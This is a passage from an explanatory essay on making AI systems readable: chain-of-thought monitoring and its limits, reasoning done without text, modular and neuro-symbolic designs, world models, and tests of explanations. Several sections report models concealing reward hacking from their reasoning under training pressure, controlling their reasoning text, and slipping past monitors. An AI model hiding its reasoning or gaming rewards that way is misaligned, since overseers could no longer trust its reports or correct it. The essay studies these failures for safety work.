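| Hidden instructions to deceive | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On the first test, removing the directions undid most of the improvement and did not affect the original model, which is good evidence that the new concepts were responsible. On the second test, removing them also made the original model worse, and about half of the improvement remained, so some of it must work through other words or outside the J-space.

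Unlike a penalty on the readout, this method doesn't directly reward the model for hiding anything. It rewards candid answers about the situation, and the readings change as a result. It doesn't avoid the problem entirely, though. After this training, "honest" and "integrity" appear in the readings because developers taught the model to talk that way. An auditor who finds them in a new situation can't assume they guide the model's behavior there, and would need to remove them and see whether the behavior changes.

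## Keeping the reasoning in readable text

Another design makes the model write down the reasoning that activation translators would otherwise try to recover. If a system can't do hard tasks without writing out its intermediate steps, the text is part of the computation, and people can follow the work by reading it. Reasoning models such as GPT-6 Astra already come fairly close to this. Before they answer or act, they write a chain of thought that can run to thousands of words.

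The proposal is older than these models. In 2022 Tamera Lanham suggested "externalized reasoning oversight", getting language models to reason in text that their answers depend on and then checking that text for signs of bad intent. In 2023 Fabien Roger proposed the "translucent thoughts hypotheses". Roughly, he guessed that the first dangerous AI systems would be language models that need text to think through anything hard, and that the text would be readable enough for a monitor to catch them.

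By 2025 companies were selling systems that fitted this description. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this a new and fragile opportunity for safety. The group, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. They distinguished models that need to think out loud from models that only tend to. Further training could easily change a tendency, so a designer who wants to rely on the text needs the model to depend on it.

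### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

A transformer's architecture gives some reason to expect this dependence. Imagine eight numbered boxes, each containing a slip with the number of another box. The model starts at box 2, reads the slip, goes to the box with that number, and repeats the process. It can't skip ahead to find which box it reaches after 12 slips, because each slip gives the location of the next.

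Suppose a toy transformer has four layers, each of which can follow one slip. By the top layer, the model has followed four slips and reached, say, box 7. Following the fifth would take another layer, and there are none left. The computation for the next token starts again at layer 1, which can't use the result from layer 4 because attention in any layer can read only what the layers below it computed at earlier positions.

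If the model writes "7", however, the token enters at the bottom of the next pass, and the model can follow four more slips from there. It reaches the twelfth slip on the third pass, after writing two intermediate results. In general,

longest chain of layers = layers in the network × tokens written, counting the answer

which is 4 × 3 = 12 here. A model with 100 layers that writes 500 tokens can run a chain of up to 50,000 layers, compared with 100 if it answers in a single token. Writing a row of dots instead of "7" wouldn't help with the boxes. The dots give the model more positions to work at, but the work at every position is still only four layers deep unless the text carries a result forward.

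The limit applies to the number of layers, not to the difficulty of the problem. A more efficient four-layer network could solve the puzzle without writing anything. Its first layer could work out where two slips lead from every box at once. The second could combine these results to cover four slips, the third could cover eight, and the fourth could add four more to reach twelve. Not every calculation allows such shortcuts, but training rewards a model for finding them where they exist.

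So researchers have to measure how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this with math problems, estimating how long each would take a strong competition student. GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated at about 40 minutes without writing out any steps, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. The best earlier model reached about 6 minutes. In September, AISI had estimated about 30 minutes for Astra and warned that the model might have seen some of the problems in training.

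### Reasoning that never becomes text

Developers can also raise the depth limit with a looped, or recurrent-depth, transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it writes a token. If the toy network runs its four layers three times, it can follow all 12 slips without writing out any steps. The number of loops still limits how many steps it can follow this way, so a looped network resembles an ordinary one with more layers.

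Continuous internal reasoning has no such limit, because the model can feed its top-layer state back in at the bottom, where a token would normally go, any number of times. Developers have a strong incentive to try this because text carries little information per token. One token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits, while a state of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 65,536 bits. But a model that reasoned this way for an hour would leave nothing to read except its final answer and its actions, so people would have to rely on tools that translate activations.

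In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra uses recurrent depth. *Astra is hard to monitor*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, collects reactions to the report. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that Astra's design might be the worst development for AI safety so far, mainly because developers could scale up the unwritten reasoning until the model hardly needed text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of computation in Astra and the company's other current models is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". In the toy network, doubling the depth would let the model follow eight slips per token, so it would need to write one intermediate result instead of two.

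Pachocki's answer largely settles the worry that Astra reasons in a private language, but it also shows that limiting depth isn't enough to keep reasoning in readable text. Astra is at most about twice as deep as a model from 2023, yet it can do far more without writing out its reasoning than any model AISI had tested before. Most of the improvement must come from what the network does within its layers.

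### Text that does the work and text that explains it afterwards

A model may write a long chain of thought that it doesn't need to reach its answer. Suppose a multiple-choice question includes the remark "I think the answer is A". The model may choose A because of the remark and then write a page of argument about the subject without mentioning the remark. Researchers call such text a rationalization, and a monitor can learn very little from it about why the model chose A.

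In 2025 Scott Emmons and colleagues argued that failures of this kind happen when the model could have answered without the text. If a hint is useful only after some calculation, the model has to write out the calculation, and the hint appears in the text. In *Where does hint following and concealment arise*, Dhoot reports the same pattern in eleven models. This suggested the convenient rule that a monitor can trust the text on any task too hard for the model to do without it.

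Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, showed that the rule is too simple. In their main experiment, an open model, Qwen3-8B, diagnosed thyroid conditions from 22-entry patient records. They first made the model answer immediately and kept only the cases in which the probability of the correct diagnosis was below 1%, so the model could not have had the answer ready and justified it afterwards. For each case, they then let it reason in text at least 1,000 times with a particular entry in the record, and as many times with that entry deleted.

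Suppose the model gets the diagnosis right in 50% of runs with the entry and 40% without it. The entry must then have contributed to at least

(50 − 40) / 50 = 20%

of the correct answers, and a trustworthy chain of thought should give it as a reason at least that often. In the experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The model almost never gave either as a reason. It often copied out the whole record before it started, so the researchers had another language model count only the entries that the reasoning actually used.

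The entries for sex and thyroxine seem to have influenced the model's reasoning as it was being written, although the model never mentioned them as reasons. Bürger's team tested whether the model could instead have worked through the lab results in text and silently taken the entries into account at the end. They took reasoning that the model had written without one of the entries, stopped it where the model had settled on an answer, and only then added the entry. This produced about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for thyroxine, so most of the influence came before that point.

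Bürger and colleagues conclude that a model may need text to reach an answer without needing it to take account of a particular fact. They expect the text to become reliable about that fact only if the model has to spend many consecutive passes mainly on that fact. Even then, the model might write the steps in a form people can't recognize, since the architecture requires only that the text carry the information forward.

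Mowshowitz similarly argues that a revolutionary can make good use of a notebook that the secret police will read, by writing down train times and leaving out what they are for. A monitor should therefore do best against misbehavior that takes a lot of dedicated planning, such as working out how to copy a model's weights to another server, and worst against a slight preference that biases many small judgments.

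The thyroid experiment used a harmless task, and the largest model in the study had 31 billion weights. The scoring method also can't show that an entry had no influence, so a model that listed every entry as a reason would get a perfect score. Despite these limits, the result rules out necessity as a guarantee.

The agent that prepared a tax return had to reconcile forty documents in many steps that build on one another, and its chain of thought would probably record most of them. But the model could quickly judge whether two invoices are duplicates without writing anything. If it dropped the note about the duplicate for a bad reason, the text might show that the note was gone but not why.

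### Why monitoring is getting harder

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines four things that might affect monitorability, which is how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing, for example whether it is about to cause harm. The four are pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text), architecture, reinforcement learning, and training on model-written data. The paper uses two proxies for monitorability: how much a model can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains.

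Models that predicted text better after pretraining could do more without writing out their reasoning, and some changes to the architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and model-written data could increase control over the text. The researchers expect models' reasoning to become less useful for monitoring them as they get smarter. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) also argues from several sources that better prediction reliably brings more unwritten reasoning. This is a problem for designers because the purpose of pretraining is to improve prediction. Leaving out a risky feature such as looping wouldn't prevent the increase in unwritten reasoning.

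Models' control over their reasoning text has changed quickly. Testers measure it by instructing a model, for example, to leave certain content out of its reasoning, then checking whether it complies. When OpenAI published such tests in March 2026, models did badly. The company saw this as good news, since a model that can't control its reasoning text would presumably struggle to hide things in it. More reinforcement learning seemed to reduce control further. By September the trend had reversed. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%, according to system card figures quoted by Mowshowitz. OpenAI's Tomek Korbak, first author of the 2025 paper, found that Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning.

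A model that can control its reasoning when told to may never do so otherwise. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared control with monitorability across 12 models and six monitoring tests, and the relationship depended on both the kind of control and the kind of test. Astra's 60.9% is a good reason to worry, but it doesn't measure how much a monitor now misses.

OpenAI's staff attribute the decline mainly to greater intelligence. Mowshowitz thinks it was too sudden for that and suspects something else contributed, perhaps recurrent depth or accidental training pressure on the text. He adds that OpenAI should hope its explanation is wrong, because a company can undo a mistake in training more easily than it can give up capability. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports more generally that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

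### What happens when training grades the text

If developers penalize a model whenever its chain of thought shows a plan to cheat, the model may learn to hide its plans instead of giving up cheating. Using a probe as a training target carries the same risk.

Google measured this in a small training run that was not part of any product. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. The model was trained on tasks that allowed reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, and the training also put pressure on its reasoning text. Over the run, signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related words in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process,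 the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate, so the pressure on the text probably caused the drop in mentions.

A monitor that had watched only the text during the first run would have reported a large improvement.

Training pressure can also affect the reasoning text indirectly. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that rewarding the wrong thing can make the reasoning harder to monitor, and lists other routes that worry researchers. Reasoning text can accidentally leak into what the grader sees. And because the same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, training it to write presentable answers may also teach it to write presentable reasoning. Pachocki adds that models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise those messages, so it becomes hard to tell which text they should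 leave alone.

### What a designer could fix in advance

The simplest rule would limit the number of layers, counting repeats in loops, that a computation can pass through between one written token and the next. An outside auditor with access to the architecture could check compliance without running any tests. The rule would prohibit continuous reasoning. It would also make models somewhat less capable, since looping reportedly improved Astra's performance, and a company that followed the rule alone could fall behind competitors that didn't. Korbak and others at OpenAI have called for the leading companies to jointly commit to such a limit.

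Because depth alone is a poor guide to what a model can do silently, a designer would also want to measure and limit what the system can do without writing. For example, the system might be required to fail, when it can't write, at problems that would take a skilled person more than ten minutes. No current technique removes unwritten reasoning and leaves everything else intact, so in practice the designer would have to use a weaker base model and let it write for longer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that longer reasoning was easier to monitor, and that a smaller model that thought for longer could match a larger one, though it used more computing. That trade is reasonable if the smaller model can do the job. But an AGI has to do most cognitive work as well as skilled people, and it isn't clear that a model weak enough to need text for ten-minute problems could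 do the hardest of that work, however long it wrote.

If developers don't train the reasoning text directly, they need less computing, but they can't correct bad reasoning where they see it and have to rely on rewarding good results. The reasoning might also ramble or contain things a company wouldn't want to show its customers, so users would probably get a cleaned-up summary and only monitors would read the original. A designer could have one component write the reasoning and another write the supervised messages, so that supervising the messages doesn't shape the reasoning.

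Another kind of training pressure may be safer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information, or how much reading the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about what the model will then produce. If four outputs are equally likely and the chain of thought narrows them to two, it has provided one bit of information.

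No monitor takes part, so the model has nothing in particular to evade. The researchers tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because someone had trained them to compress it or to get past a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. However, text can predict an output very well without giving the reason for it. If a thyroid model wrote down its diagnosis early, its text would predict the output, but a reader still wouldn't know that the patient's sex had affected the result.

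Whatever a designer chooses, someone has to keep checking that it still works. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) divides monitoring into a chain of five conditions, the last being that the monitor catches the harm, and proposes a published indicator for each. If several indicators get worse at once, the earliest in the chain shows where monitoring first failed. Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) explains that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers turns that request into a filing to the EU's AI Office.

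OpenAI says in Astra's system card that it won't let monitoring degrade "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned. Mowshowitz considers this too vague to set an example for other companies, and wants OpenAI to specify the limit. A number would be most useful if OpenAI chose it before training the next model, when it doesn't yet know what it would have to give up to stay within the limit.

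## Building the system from explicit parts

The designs described so far keep one large network at the center and try to make its internals or its written reasoning readable. A developer could instead split the work among many parts, give each one a specified job, and have them pass each other results that people can check. The agent that prepared a tax return, for example, could use a language model only to copy the supplier, date, invoice number and amount from each of the forty documents into a table. An ordinary program would then mark repeated invoice numbers and add up the remaining amounts. The note about the duplicate would be an entry in the table, so it could not get lost when the agent condensed its history.

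Today's agents already combine a network with ordinary software, but the network makes most of the decisions. A system of explicit parts leaves more of those decisions to readable programs or to people, so the opaque parts have smaller jobs. Some jobs are hard to shrink, though. If a supplier sends the same bill twice under different invoice numbers, the system has to recognize that both bills are for one purchase, and a simple rule won't do that reliably.

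### Cognitive Emulation

In February 2023 the AI safety company Conjecture proposed Cognitive Emulation, a way to build AI systems that solve tasks by the same steps people use. According to Conjecture's *2 Years* (2024), the idea began to form in late summer 2022, after the company had tried interpretability and several other approaches without success.

Developers would write down the steps a competent person takes to do a task and build a module for each one. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes libraries of such modules, each working at about human level. "Emulation" here means reproducing these steps, not copying a brain. The system uses language models sparingly, for specific and predictable tasks, and a person can edit how it solves a problem. The design excludes ever larger general models, autonomous agents and big black boxes. It also excludes training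 a network on the end result of a whole task, because then nobody has specified the steps in between.

The safety argument is that laws and institutions assume human abilities, and people have long experience with work at that level. If developers know what every module can do, they should notice before the system exceeds that level. Conjecture accepted that such a system would be less powerful than a superintelligence, and thought misuse by people would then be a bigger risk than the system pursuing its own aims.

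The company withheld most of the technical details because it thought other developers were racing to build the most powerful systems they could. It did not explain how to find the steps behind a skill that people can't put into words, such as a scientist's sense of which experiment is worth running. It also gave no method for calculating a system's abilities from those of its modules. The second gap is serious because the safety argument depends on keeping the whole system within human limits, and a thousand human-level modules running nonstop at computer speed could together do things no person can.

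Readers also asked whether such a system could compete with ordinary deep learning, and how it would find users if it couldn't. The history of chess programs gives some reason to doubt that it could compete. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, needed extensive specialized human work. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, needed much less and became far stronger. Conjecture's proposal used the same comparison to illustrate how developers gain power by giving up understanding. Another reader pointed out that human-level organizations often behave badly, so staying within human limits does not by itself make a system safe.

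By December 2024 the plan had changed. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) put Cognitive Emulation last of five phases. The first phases were a platform for running small AI programs and a programming language, CTAC, with built-in calls to language models. One sample line of code prompts a model to pick a random fluffy mammal and stores the answer. The line is easy to read, but it doesn't show why the model chose a particular animal. Readers learn less from the code as more of a program's work happens inside such calls.

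Voyager, a 2023 system described in the roadmap, is a good example of how a collection of readable parts can become disorderly. It has GPT-4 play Minecraft by writing short programs, which it saves as skills and reuses inside later ones. GPT-4 acts in the game only through this code, so a person can read a skill before it runs, pause it while it runs, or review the record afterwards. Some of the skills were sensible, such as one for crafting a chest, but others, with names like "mineFiveCoalOresV2", nearly duplicated other skills. Leahy and Alfour saw keeping such a library orderly as the main problem of their third phase.

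They also wanted "empty" language models, which would first learn patterns of reasoning without facts. Developers could then add facts one at a time and check what the model inferred from each. Conjecture couldn't afford to train one. In March 2026 Leahy announced that the company was winding down, and he joined ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of superintelligence. The proposal therefore remains largely untested.

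### Checkpoints that people can change

Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks with symbolic programs, which work on explicit facts and rules. Yang (2026) argues in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* that these systems could let people control a computation while it is still running. Such a system would have several checkpoints between input and output. Each checkpoint's content would have to be understandable to people without an interpretability tool, and the rest of the computation would have to depend on that content, so that changing it changes what follows.

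Yang gives the example of a customer-service agent that handles refunds, with a checkpoint at the refund amount. Suppose a network reads a complaint and records in separate entries that the item is defective, cost $48 and arrived 12 days ago. A written rule grants a full refund for defective items within 30 days. If the refund entry then reads $480, an auditor can change it to $48 before the system pays. The correction takes effect because the payment program gets the amount from that entry. Editing a feature inside an ordinary network has less predictable effects, as the tests of Steerling-8B's concepts showed.

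A concept layer inside one network lets people check the computation at only one point. Yang considers that too few, since a computation with many steps can go wrong before or after it. A chain of thought is also insufficient on this account. An auditor can reject a sentence the model has written, but can't tell from the sentence which part of the computation produced it. Requiring every part of the network to be readable would be too strict, because a network without superposition could hold far fewer concepts. However, the recent work on readable neurons makes it less certain that large models rely on superposition.

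Yang takes NLProlog, a question-answering system, as a model for the design. It looks for a proof of each possible answer, using sentences from a text as facts. To work out which country Maria was born in, it might use this rule:

born in country(person, country) ← born in(person, city) and located in(city, country)

The text may contain "Maria grew up in Porto", which doesn't exactly match "born in", so a network scores how similar the two phrases are. Suppose it gives that match 0.6 and gives "lies in" and "located in" 0.95. If the system rates a proof by its weakest match, this proof gets 0.6. A reader can see that the answer depends on treating "grew up in" as "born in" and can reject that step, but can't see why the network gave the match 0.6.

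The refund agent has the same weakness. The network might mark an item as defective whenever the customer sounds angry, and the checkpoint would look normal. An intervention can also fail if information bypasses the checkpoint. If the program that writes to the customer reads the original complaint as well as the corrected entry, it could still promise $480.

Yang reports no experiments, and most existing neuro-symbolic systems apply a small network to a narrow task. There are three obstacles to building a general system. First, it would need a set of symbols that covers as many subjects as a language model does. The Cyc project has tried to write down general knowledge by hand since the 1980s without succeeding, so Yang proposes merging the many symbolic systems that already exist. Second, developers would need a way to connect networks and rules that isn't a fixed workflow for one task.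 Third, they would have to decide which knowledge belongs in rules. An exact rule can check whether a computer file matches its checksum, but whether two words are near-synonyms is a matter of degree. The judgment about the two bills with different numbers is more like the near-synonym case, so even a good neuro-symbolic tax agent would probably leave it to a network.

### When readable parts make an unreadable system

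People may understand every part of a system and still not know why the whole failed. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for systems in which several agents plan, use tools and share a memory. Suppose an investigator has a map of the pixels that mattered to the vision module, a list of the words the planner attended to and a log of every tool call. All three may be accurate, but they describe different kinds of things in different units, and there is no obvious way to combine them and find out which module was at fault.

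This is harder when an error causes a visible failure only several steps later. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a module's perception error at step t limits the reasoning at step t + 2, affects the choice of tool at t + 4 and causes a visible failure at t + 7. As with the tax agent's condensed notes, an explanation of the last step alone would leave out the cause. When a system serves many users at once, the investigator also has to work out which records belong to the request that failed.

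The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit among inputs and the basis of the popular tool SHAP, doesn't help. It adds the components in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the result when it joins. Suppose a system needs perception, planning and a tool, and scores 1 if it has all three and 0 otherwise. The component that joins last gets all the credit, and each is last in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3 regardless of which one tends to make mistakes. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method can't assign credit in systems whose parts depend on each other like this.

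Small errors also add up. If every step is right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the result, a run of 50 steps succeeds about 0.99⁵⁰ = 61% of the time. An auditor who checked any one step would nearly always find it correct.

Explicit parts let an investigator test where a failed run went wrong, provided the system saves its complete state after every step. She can restart the run several times from a saved state and see how often it succeeds. If restarts from step 400 usually succeed and restarts from step 500 almost always fail, the mistake probably happened between those steps. She could then keep halving the interval, and would need about ten sets of restarts to locate a single mistake in a run of 1,000 steps. This works less well if several small mistakes caused the failure together, or if the outside world has changed since the run.

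Zhu and colleagues note that few deployed systems keep detailed logs of intermediate states and messages between agents, and even fewer could support a test like this. Their paper is a review and a research agenda, so it doesn't test a solution. They propose building systems with deliberate faults and measuring whether an explanation helps people find the faults. They also want regulators to require evidence about whole systems, since a system could fail even if every component passed inspection.

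### A readable model of the world

Several researchers propose separating knowledge from action. One part of the system would represent how the world works, and another part, or a person, would decide what to do. An inspector could then study the system's knowledge without having to work out its goals.

The most ambitious proposal for readability is Thane Ruthenis's *Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* (2025). He wants an algorithm that turns data into a symbolic model of the world with no agent attached. People would use the model to solve problems that are too hard for them now, including how to make AGI safe.

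Ruthenis begins with how people understand complicated things. They divide a body into organs, organs into tissues and tissues into cells, and each step is simple once they understand the previous one. He thinks this works because the world has that structure. A program that describes a large dataset as briefly as possible should capture the structure too, because stating a shared pattern once takes less space than repeating it. For example, listing the even numbers from 2 to 2,000 takes several thousand characters, while the Python expression `range(2, 2001, 2)` takes 17.

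To keep the result readable, Ruthenis would measure length in a language people know, such as Python. He expects this to exclude neural networks, because every weight would add to the length. The algorithm could still invent new concepts, but it would have to define them in terms of earlier ones, so a reader who didn't understand a term could trace its definition back to familiar code and work forward again. He compares the remaining work to understanding a complex codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

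That last step is less certain than it looks. A network with a billion weights takes up about 2 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, while the Pile, a well-known collection of training text, takes up about 800 gigabytes. If a network of that size shortened the description of the Pile by 100 gigabytes, it would save far more space than it takes up. The method would exclude networks only if a structured program could do as well in less space. Ruthenis assumes this follows from the structure of the world.

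Short programs can also be hard to read. Small networks trained to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2, have learned to do it with sines and cosines. Translating this method into Python would give a valid program, but few readers would recognize it as `(a + b) % 12`. A commenter on the agenda noted that the shorter of two programs is sometimes harder to understand, and doubted that any language could make everything written in it readable. Another commenter questioned whether people understand their own models of the world as well as Ruthenis thinks, since experts often can't explain their judgment. This commenter guessed, with huge uncertainty, that a readable world model taken from GPT-10 would be about as useful as an ordinary GPT-6.

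Ruthenis divides the compression task into three problems. The first is how to learn a higher-level concept from its low-level parts, and he considers the theory for this well developed. The second is how to recognize a known structure in an unfamiliar form, which he understands informally but has not yet expressed mathematically. The third is how to sort raw data into sets that share a structure, and he has only preliminary ideas for it. In a progress update on the funding site Manifund, he gives himself a 50% chance of having the theory within 2027 and an 80% chance by the end of 2028. He also sees two ways the plan could fail. The algorithm would itself be a powerful optimizer, so he wants a mathematical guarantee that it only builds the model. A version that runs in a reasonable time might also need a new idea as important as deep learning.

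Researchers have built much smaller world models out of code. The program in *One Life to Learn* (2025) explores a partly random environment without being given a goal, and writes symbolic rules for how that environment behaves, which people can read and edit. By simulating different strategies in its model, the program correctly identified the better ones. But earlier methods of this kind learned quickly only when someone supplied the symbols, such as a list of the objects in a game. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) addresses ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, because those methods fail when both the symbols and the goal are unknown and keep changing. An AGI would constantly face that situation, in settings much messier than a game.

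### Scientist AI and guaranteed safety

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, proposed Scientist AI with colleagues in 2025. It would have one part that generates theories to explain data and another that answers questions by weighing those theories. It would have no goals of its own. Instead of relying on its best theory, it would average over all of them:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

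Bengio's group suggest using it to check the actions of other AI systems. Suppose an agent wants to delete some old files. One theory, with a probability of 90%, is that the files are spare copies, in which case deleting them has a 0.1% chance of causing harm. The other, with a probability of 10%, is that they are the only records, in which case the chance of harm is 20%. The overall probability of harm is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 2.1%. A guard with a limit of 1% would block the deletion, but would allow it if it used only the more probable theory.

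An inspector could read the two theories and see that the second one led to the decision. However, nobody can add up every possible theory, so Bengio's group would train neural networks to approximate the sum. The networks that generate and weigh the theories would be opaque, and an inspector would not see any theory they failed to generate. People could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer.

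*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others, proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may put an upper limit on the probability of failure instead of ruling failure out.

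The system that chooses the actions can remain a black box, because people inspect the world model and the specification instead. That could be much easier for a narrow task. A specification for the tax agent might require that no purchase count twice, but the proof would depend on how the world model represents purchases. If the world model treats every invoice number as a separate purchase, the verifier could correctly prove that a return is safe even though the return includes the supplier's second bill for the same purchase. A world model for an AGI would have to cover people, companies and computers well enough to predict what happens when the system acts on them. Nobody knows how to write such a model, and if a network learned it, people would have to interpret that network.

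### Learning from a model without deploying it

Chris Olah of Anthropic has suggested that developers could train a powerful model to make predictions, then study what it has learned and use the knowledge themselves. Evan Hubinger described this idea, called microscope AI, in a 2019 post about Olah's views. The model could be an ordinary network, with no new architecture. It would never act in the world, so a hidden aim would have fewer ways to do harm. But the approach works only if interpretability tools can recover knowledge that people don't already have, and most current tools describe a model in terms of concepts people already know.

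The best evidence that they can comes from chess. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players didn't know. When AlphaZero considers a move, it searches through many possible continuations. The researchers compared its activations along the line of play it chose, h⁺, with those along a worse line, h⁻. They looked for a direction v that satisfied

v · h⁺ ≥ v · h⁻

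across many such pairs, using as few nonzero entries as possible. A direction like this represents something the preferred lines have in common.

Most such directions wouldn't be worth teaching, so the researchers filtered them. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and kept the concept if the training helped it find the right moves in new positions. They also required each concept to fit AlphaZero's games better than games between people. Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts and studied AlphaZero's solutions, and all four did better on a new set of puzzles. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) cite this as an example of interpretability research that led to a specific action whose value the researchers then demonstrated.

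With only four players, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts rather than from practice with that kind of puzzle. Because the concepts had no existing names, the grandmasters learned them from examples, and no one wrote them down as rules that others could check. Chess is also an unusually favorable case, because the rules are fixed and AlphaZero's own search can identify good moves. A biologist who extracted an unfamiliar concept from a model of cells would need experiments to find out whether it was true.

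Microscope AI would also lack much of what makes AGI attractive, because the model would supply knowledge and people would still have to do the work. A company whose competitor let agents work on their own for days would be under pressure to do the same. Ruthenis's world model has the same disadvantage, as does Scientist AI when people use it only to answer questions.

### Must a more powerful predictor be more complex?

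In 2006 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved a result about programs that predict the next digit in an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. The result seems to count against any hope of a simple, readable AGI. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions. A predictor learns a sequence if it predicts every digit correctly from some point on.

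For any predictor, there is a sequence it can never learn. Suppose a predictor guesses 0 first and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat. It will fail on a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of its guess. It guesses 0, so the first digit is 1. It then guesses 1, so the second digit is 0. The sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which is very simple, yet the predictor gets every digit wrong.

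The same trick works on any predictor p. A program can generate the sequence that defeats p by running p and reversing each guess, so it needs to contain only p and a few extra instructions of total length c. If p has complexity K(p), the sequence therefore has a complexity of at most K(p) + c. Now suppose p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. The sequence that defeats it must be more complex than that, so

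K(p) > n − c

If c is 100 bits, a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to 1 million bits must be more than 999,900 bits long.

Legg's theorem rules out a short program that can learn to predict everything up to a high level of complexity. The theorem applies only to programs that computers can run, so it doesn't cover Solomonoff induction, an ideal predictor that has an elegant mathematical definition but that no computer can carry out. Legg also proved that for any fixed set of mathematical axioms, beyond some level of power, nobody can use those axioms to prove that a particular predictor is that powerful, even if it is. People may still be able to prove narrower facts about a powerful system, such as that it never sends a payment without approval.

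An AGI would need to learn only the patterns it meets in the real world, not every sequence up to some complexity. The theorem gives no minimum size for such a system. It also concerns a program's length, which is different from its readability. A million bits is 125 kilobytes, less than the text of a typical novel, and even a much longer program can be manageable if it is well organized. Ruthenis compares his world model to Wikipedia, which is far too large for anyone to memorize but easy to use because readers can go straight to the article they need. Engineers also build and maintain game engines and epidemic simulators that no single person fully understands.

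Whether a complex system is modular depends largely on how many of its parts affect each other. A system with 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs, but if each part exchanges information with only 10 others, there are 5,000 connections to check. Legg's theorem neither rules out such an arrangement nor shows that a capable system can have one. A critic of symbolic designs imagines replacing a 100-million-weight image classifier with 5 million lines of Python containing a million meaningless variable names. The program would be only slightly easier to understand than the network.

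Good organization helps most in finding out what a particular module does. To rule out a hidden trigger such as the year 2024, an inspector would still have to check every module that has access to the date.

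## Testing whether an explanation is true and complete

Whichever design developers choose, they need to know whether an explanation matches what the network computes and whether it leaves out anything important. Researchers have several tests for this. The weaker tests are practical for large models, but some wrong explanations pass them. The strictest tests have worked only on small networks or narrow tasks.

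### A toy circuit with a backup

Suppose a tiny network checks expense claims, each with two amounts. It should flag a claim if either amount is over $300, and it always gets this right. It has three units:

- A is 1 if the first amount is over $300, and 0 otherwise.
- B is 1 if the second amount is over $300, and 0 otherwise.
- C is 0.6 if either amount is over $300, and −0.6 if neither is.

The network adds the three values and flags the claim if the total is over 0.5. The total is −0.6 for a claim with no large amounts and 1.6 for a claim with one.

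An inspector proposes that A and B do all the work and that C doesn't matter. This is wrong, because C carries the same information and also affects the total. If each amount has an even chance of being over $300, independently of the other, her explanation does as follows on four tests:

| Test | What the inspector does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting activations | Predicts A and B on new claims | Every prediction is right |
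| Ablation | Holds C at its average, 0.3 | Every flag is right |
| Simulated activations | Replaces A and B with values calculated from her explanation | Every flag is right |
| Causal scrubbing | Takes C from another claim, chosen at random | 69% of decisions are right |

### Prediction, ablation and simulation

Predicting when a unit will be active on new inputs is the weakest test. The inspector's labels for A and B are perfect, but this gives no evidence that the network uses either unit.

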